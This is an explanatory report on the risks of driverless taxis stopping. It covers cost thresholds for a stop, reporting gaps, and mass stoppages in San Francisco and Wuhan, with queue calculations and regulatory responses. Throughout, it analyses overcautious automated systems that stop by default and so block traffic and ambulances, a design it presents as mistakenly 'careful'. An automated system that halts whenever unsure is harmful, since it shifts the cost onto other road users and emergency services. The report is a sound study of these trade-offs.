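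The risk of stopping in traffic can look negligible when crashes are counted per mile, but much higher when they are counted per stop. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and makes 20,000 unplanned stops in traffic, and other drivers hit 40 of the stopped cars. That is 0.4 crashes per million miles, or one crash for every 500 stops. After even 1,500 stops without a crash, a company could say with 95% confidence only that the risk per stop was below about 1 in 500. Even with a precise rate, the company wouldn't know what would have happened if the cars had kept going. It could at best estimate that by replaying the situations in a simulator.

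### The cost of a needless stop

Designers still have to decide how sure a robot must be of a hazard before it stops. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm if the robot carries on and the hazard is real, and S the harm from a needless stop. If a justified stop prevents the harm and costs nothing itself, stopping has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)S, or p > S / (S + M)

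Suppose M is 1,000 units. A needless stop does 1 unit of harm to the company, through a late passenger and a lost fare, and an average of 19 units to everyone else, through delays and the occasional crash or blocked ambulance. If the company counts only the harm to itself, the car should stop whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it counts the harm to everyone, the car should stop only when p is above 20/1,020, or about 2%.

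In the earlier example of a monitor for rare anomalies, 0.94% of the alarms were real. A company that ignored the harm its stops cause other people would stop for every alarm, while one that counted that harm would not. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company can make too many stops while believing it is being careful. A company can also make too few stops if it gives too little weight to harm outside the vehicle when it estimates M.

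S also depends on the place, so a robot could require more certainty before it stops on a tram line than beside a kerb. The robot can often slow down instead, which affects other people less than stopping and gives its sensors time to collect data that raises or lowers p.

Koopman uses the Cruise crash to illustrate the trade-off between braking for nothing ("phantom braking") and reacting too late to a real obstacle. In the half second or so between the woman landing in the lane and the brake command, the car covered about 4.4 of the 6.55 metres available. A car that braked on weaker evidence would have hit her more slowly or not at all, but it would also have braked more often for plastic bags and shadows, with other cars behind it.

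### Unsafe stops that go unreported

Estimating S requires records of stops that went wrong, and the new UN rules may not provide them. SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft rules did not require manufacturers to report a successful stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other road users during a manoeuvre that ended in a successful stop. SAE's proposed revision kept the draft's four descriptions of when to report, so it seems to leave this gap open.

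The text adopted in June probably did not close this gap either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the adopted regulation consists of the draft and a set of final amendments. UNECE's summary of those amendments lists changes to the fallback requirements and data recording, and many corrections to numbering and wording, but nothing about reporting where a vehicle stopped. The fallback changes could still have an indirect effect if they alter which stops count as successful.

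The accompanying guidance can't add the missing duty, because its drafters intended it to explain the rules "without introducing new obligations", as GlobalAutoRegs notes. The regulation has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and negotiators were still revising the guidance on it in May, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry. But a rule against disrupting traffic doesn't require manufacturers to report each disruption. If a car stopped as designed and blocked an ambulance without touching anything, the manufacturer might not have to report the stop as a failed fallback.

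Reporting rules are also less useful when companies leave out important facts. American rules required Cruise to report its crash to the federal road-safety regulator after one day, ten days and thirty days. By the first deadline, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise left this out of its first two reports and included it only in the third, after California had suspended its permits.

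## When one failure stops a whole fleet

A robotaxi that stops in a lane for a few minutes delays the drivers behind it, and one remote assistant or tow crew can usually deal with it. If 100 robotaxis stop in the same city within a few minutes, the company won't have enough assistants and crews for all of them, and the cars may block each other's way out. Simultaneous stops usually come from a common-cause failure, because the cars in a fleet share servers, software, phone networks, remote staff and streets.

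Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 is stuck 0.1% of the time, or about 1.4 minutes a day. On average, 0.8 cars are stuck at any moment. If the cars fail independently, six or more are stuck at once for only about 16 seconds a day, so a crew that can handle five at once is nearly always enough. Suppose instead that the cars never get stuck individually, but a shared server fails 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and stops all of them. The average is still 0.8, but during an outage the same crew faces 800 stopped cars. The two fleets would look the same in a safety report that gave only the average.

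김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, summarises Chinese commentary that a safe stop can be the correct response for one car but endanger traffic across a city when dozens of cars stop at once.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco, according to Cyprus Mail. The traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stood at junctions with hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

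Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go. With so many signals dark at once, these requests came in what Waymo called "a concentrated spike". Answers arrived late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo's reply to Senator Markey two months later helps explain why the company had accepted this dependence. A car may ask for help as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before anyone answers. A slow answer therefore matters little on an ordinary day, but during the blackout the wait for these extra checks held cars up.

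The reply also describes a fallback for a lost connection, in which the car looks for a suitable place to pull over. That fallback may not start when the connection works but nobody is free to answer, because heartbeats keep arriving. The car needs a separate timer for unanswered questions. Interiano describes a similar requirement for Aurora's trucks, which must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason. Waymo's cars may have had no such timer, or one too long for a busy junction, but this is unclear from the company's statement.

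Soon after the event, Smith suggested that the power cut might have disabled the phone network, that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested, or that Waymo might have had more requests than it could manage. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, but it does not rule out the others at particular junctions.

The most detailed figures come second-hand from GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. It summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, based on hundreds of pages of records from public bodies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to this summary, public hearings revealed that Waymo cars had stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and that people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. If the first figure is right, these stops lasted at least 53 hours in total.

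Dividing the 1,600 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because one car may have stopped many times, some stops may have happened away from dark signals, and others may have ended in a successful crossing. The figures suggest that most stops ended without anyone moving the car by hand.

The stops also did more harm than they would have on an ordinary day. Emergency calls to 911 rose by 40%, so ambulances and fire engines needed clear roads just as the cars were blocking them. GSMinfo reports that one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes freeing another. Six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The mayor could not reach the company at first. When he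 got through to one of its chief executives, he demanded that Waymo suspend the service, and it did.

Afterwards Waymo announced a software update that would give the whole fleet "specific power outage context" so that the cars could proceed more decisively. The company said its confirmation process dated from its early deployment and was now being adapted to a larger fleet. The update makes sense because a car with information that the whole district has lost power has less need to request confirmation at each signal. But it addresses only one cause of a surge in requests, and a flood or an earthquake would lead cars to request help with different problems.

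### How fast the queue grows

A short calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Waymo told the senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. The other numbers here are assumed. Suppose an assistant needs two minutes for each answer, and 800 cars in a blackout each ask a question every five minutes. The assistants can answer

70 / 2 = 35 requests a minute

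while the cars send

800 / 5 = 160 requests a minute

so the backlog at first grows by 125 a minute.

If waiting cars send no new questions, the queue's growth slows as fewer cars are left driving. The queue settles when the cars still driving send only 35 questions a minute, which takes 35 × 5 = 175 cars. The other 625 are then waiting, each for about 18 minutes. Roughly 400 cars would already be waiting after the first five minutes.

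If waiting cars instead repeat their requests every five minutes, the backlog keeps growing by 125 a minute. After ten minutes it contains 1,250 requests from 800 cars. Many are duplicates or describe a scene that has since changed, but assistants still have to open them. Smith has observed across the industry that systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and he warns that they can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone would.

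The result depends heavily on the assumed two minutes. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and 70 assistants could keep up with 160 requests a minute if each answer took 26 seconds or less. However, a crowded junction without lights probably takes longer to assess than a parked lorry. The 70 assistants also served all of Waymo's cities, with more than 3,000 cars in total, and each could answer only the types of request they were certified for, so fewer than 70 would have been available to San Francisco.

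Waymo has four assistance centres, and if one has an outage, its work moves to the others. This doesn't add capacity when all four are working and the number of requests jumps. Waymo can also bring in more assistants, but in the example they would have to start within minutes, since nearly 600 cars are waiting after a quarter of an hour.

### Gridlock on 4 July 2026

Gridlock can also stop a fleet, even without a fault in the cars, the servers or the power supply. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in the gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away. One resident spent two hours in the traffic.

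A traffic jam alone should not empty a full battery. If a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2 kilowatts, they use 4 kilowatt-hours in two hours, less than 5% of the roughly 90 kilowatt-hours that the battery of Waymo's electric Jaguar holds. The cars that ran out had therefore probably started the evening with little charge, or had stood for much longer. A company could require more charge before a large event, since a car stuck in a jam cannot reach a charger.

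The update for power cuts would have helped little here, because the traffic lights were not the main problem. Gridlock also makes towing harder, because the tow truck has to get through it.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that more than 100 had stopped. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out. The police reported no injuries.

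FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account. The car hesitated slightly after setting off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message saying that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached customer service, who said there was a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

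凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the SOS button several times, but the system cut off each call. The passenger had to call the company's hotline more than 20 times to reach anyone. A company can reasonably promise help in five minutes when one car has stopped, but not when 100 have. If Baidu had ten crews in the city and each needed 20 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take more than three hours.

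The police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause of the stoppage and said that the investigation was continuing. Two days later, an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). On 5 September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not explained the stoppage.

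Press accounts are more specific. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

The first passenger's SOS call went through within seconds, so a phone connection was working there. This suggests the fault was in Baidu's servers rather than the local masts, unless the SOS button used a different network. The words "network fault" are weaker evidence, since the customer service worker may only have been repeating a supervisor. Baidu operated hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so 100 may have been only part of the fleet. The fault may have affected only some cars, or others may have stopped at the kerb, where nobody reported them. A bad software update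 or a mistaken stop command from a server could have looked the same from the street.

If the press explanation is right, two weaknesses caused the stoppage. A server or its connection failed, and the cars' fallback was to stop in lane. The fallback is harder to justify, because a car whose driving software runs on board can reach a shoulder or the next exit without a connection. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and described stopping as a deliberate way to keep people safe, so the software may have worked as its designers intended.

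### How to keep a failure from spreading

A company can reduce the number of questions, answer them faster or take cars off the road. The table applies each remedy to the queue from the blackout example. The last column shows how many cars are waiting for an answer or getting one after the queue settles. The figures leave out random bunching of requests, which would make some of the queues longer.

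| Change | Requests a minute at the start | Answers possible a minute | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 35 | 625 |
| Twice as many assistants | 160 | 70 | 450 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 80 | 35 | 225 |
| Each answer takes 30 seconds | 160 | 140 | 100 |
| Cars settle 80% of questions themselves | 32 | 35 | about 60 |

Doubling the staff would still leave more than half the cars waiting. To keep up with 160 requests a minute at two minutes each, the company would need 320 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. It could train other employees to answer simple questions in an emergency, but those employees would need regular practice.

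Moving decisions on board works best in the example, and it also works when the radio link fails, but cars then pass dark signals without outside confirmation. Suppose the confirmation check prevents one crash in every 100,000 crossings, an invented figure. Without it, 7,000 crossings would lead to 0.07 extra crashes on average. Whether avoiding hundreds of long stops justifies the added risk depends on how severe the crashes are and whom the stops delay. A company could keep the check for unusual junctions and let the cars proceed alone at simple ones.

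Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, gives remote staff a larger role. She told Cyprus Mail that remote operations exist to have people available when the system doesn't respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Such staffing can still work alongside onboard decisions, because cars that handle dark traffic signals alone leave remote staff free to help those that are stuck.

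The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one Waymo car is waiting behind another, answering the rear car's request achieves nothing until the front car moves. Treating each car separately, such as by always answering the oldest request first, can therefore waste the assistants' time. The software should find the car that would free the most others by moving, and delete requests that cars have already resolved.

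Staggering helps when many cars would otherwise do the same thing at once. After a server outage, 800 cars might all try to reconnect within a second and overload the server again. If each car waits a random time of up to a minute, about 13 connect per second. A company can also install new software on 5% of the fleet first, so that a bad update stops 40 cars instead of 800. Neither measure reduces the total work, and staggering would not have helped in Wuhan if every car eventually stopped in its lane.

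Geofencing keeps cars out of a defined area. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco now uses it at large events, because the mayor's office considers robotaxis reliable in normal conditions but not in unusual ones. This works for a fireworks display because the city knows the time and place in advance. In a blackout, the company first has to find out which streets have lost power, then send the new boundary to the cars. If the blackout has also cut the radio link, the cars won't receive it, so each car needs its no-stopping zones stored on board.

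Withdrawing cars early takes them off the road before requests for help start to queue. Waymo did this ahead of the storms of November 2026. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This automatically links the size of the fleet to the number of people who can help it. But withdrawal works only while the cars can still move, and each car needs a parking space. Sending 800 cars through dark junctions to a few depots could produce the requests the company wants to avoid, so many would do better to park at the nearest legal kerb.

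### China's licence pause and its new standard

In April 2026 China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that relied on unnamed sources. The pause prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Three government agencies had called in officials from cities with driverless services and told them to review their own safety arrangements. Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

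The review of the industry finished in late June, and by 23 July some cities had begun gradually issuing licences again, according to The Straits Times, which also relied on unnamed sources. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In early August, before the public had learned what stopped the service, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on suburban roads, away from the busy centre. Users in one district completed trips, while those in another could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

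China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026. The authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard specifies when a vehicle must start its minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. Baidu's Apollo unit helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

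The clearest account of what the standard requires after a lost connection is 凤凰网's paraphrase of the June draft, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft as paraphrased, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard system and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This would not clearly forbid what happened in Wuhan, because a car can also stop in its lane by itself, and much depends on what counts as "reasonable".

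Another requirement, that the system drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, might be stricter in practice. Such a driver would not stop in the middle lane of a ring road because a phone had lost its connection.

Shanghai's local rules cover staffing in more detail. They took effect on 30 October 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide produced with the help of language models that its compiler does not consider authoritative. When a driverless test or demonstration vehicle gets stuck, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer by default, although the city can approve one officer for every three vehicles. Waymo has 70 assistants for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, but they only answer questions, so the jobs are not directly comparable.

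A fleet of 800 vehicles with one officer for every three would have 267 officers. If each question took two minutes, they could answer about 133 a minute, nearly four times as many as in the blackout example. The 15-minute rule would be harder to meet in a mass stoppage, because a company with 20 field staff can easily send someone to one stuck car but not to 100 at once.

### California's rules on remote staff

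California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission looked into the December blackout. The DMV said it was discussing emergency response with Waymo and other companies. It was also preparing rules to ensure that remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness".

The California DMV was already revising its regulations when the blackout happened. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that it took comments on one revised version until 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout. It published a second revision for comment from 21 January to 5 February 2026. The department therefore had a chance to respond to the blackout, but the dates do not show that it changed the rules for that reason.

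A rule that defined remote staff as only remote drivers would miss the assistants whose answers came late in San Francisco, because Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. California regulates the training of assistants to some extent, since Zoox cites a state training requirement in its reply to Senator Markey. But training improves the quality of answers, and the reported problem in the blackout was that too many cars sent requests at once.

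Cummings and Koopman told Cyprus Mail that companies should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, to show they can cope with large-scale failures. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and phone masts, and fill the streets with people within a minute, so a company would have to test its remedies together as well as one at a time.

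Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and cars blocking the road. They want to involve local officials, who Smith says are among the "best informed and yet least empowered" people in the field. In Texas, for example, the state regulates driverless cars, so Austin city officials can do little more than forward residents' complaints to the company.
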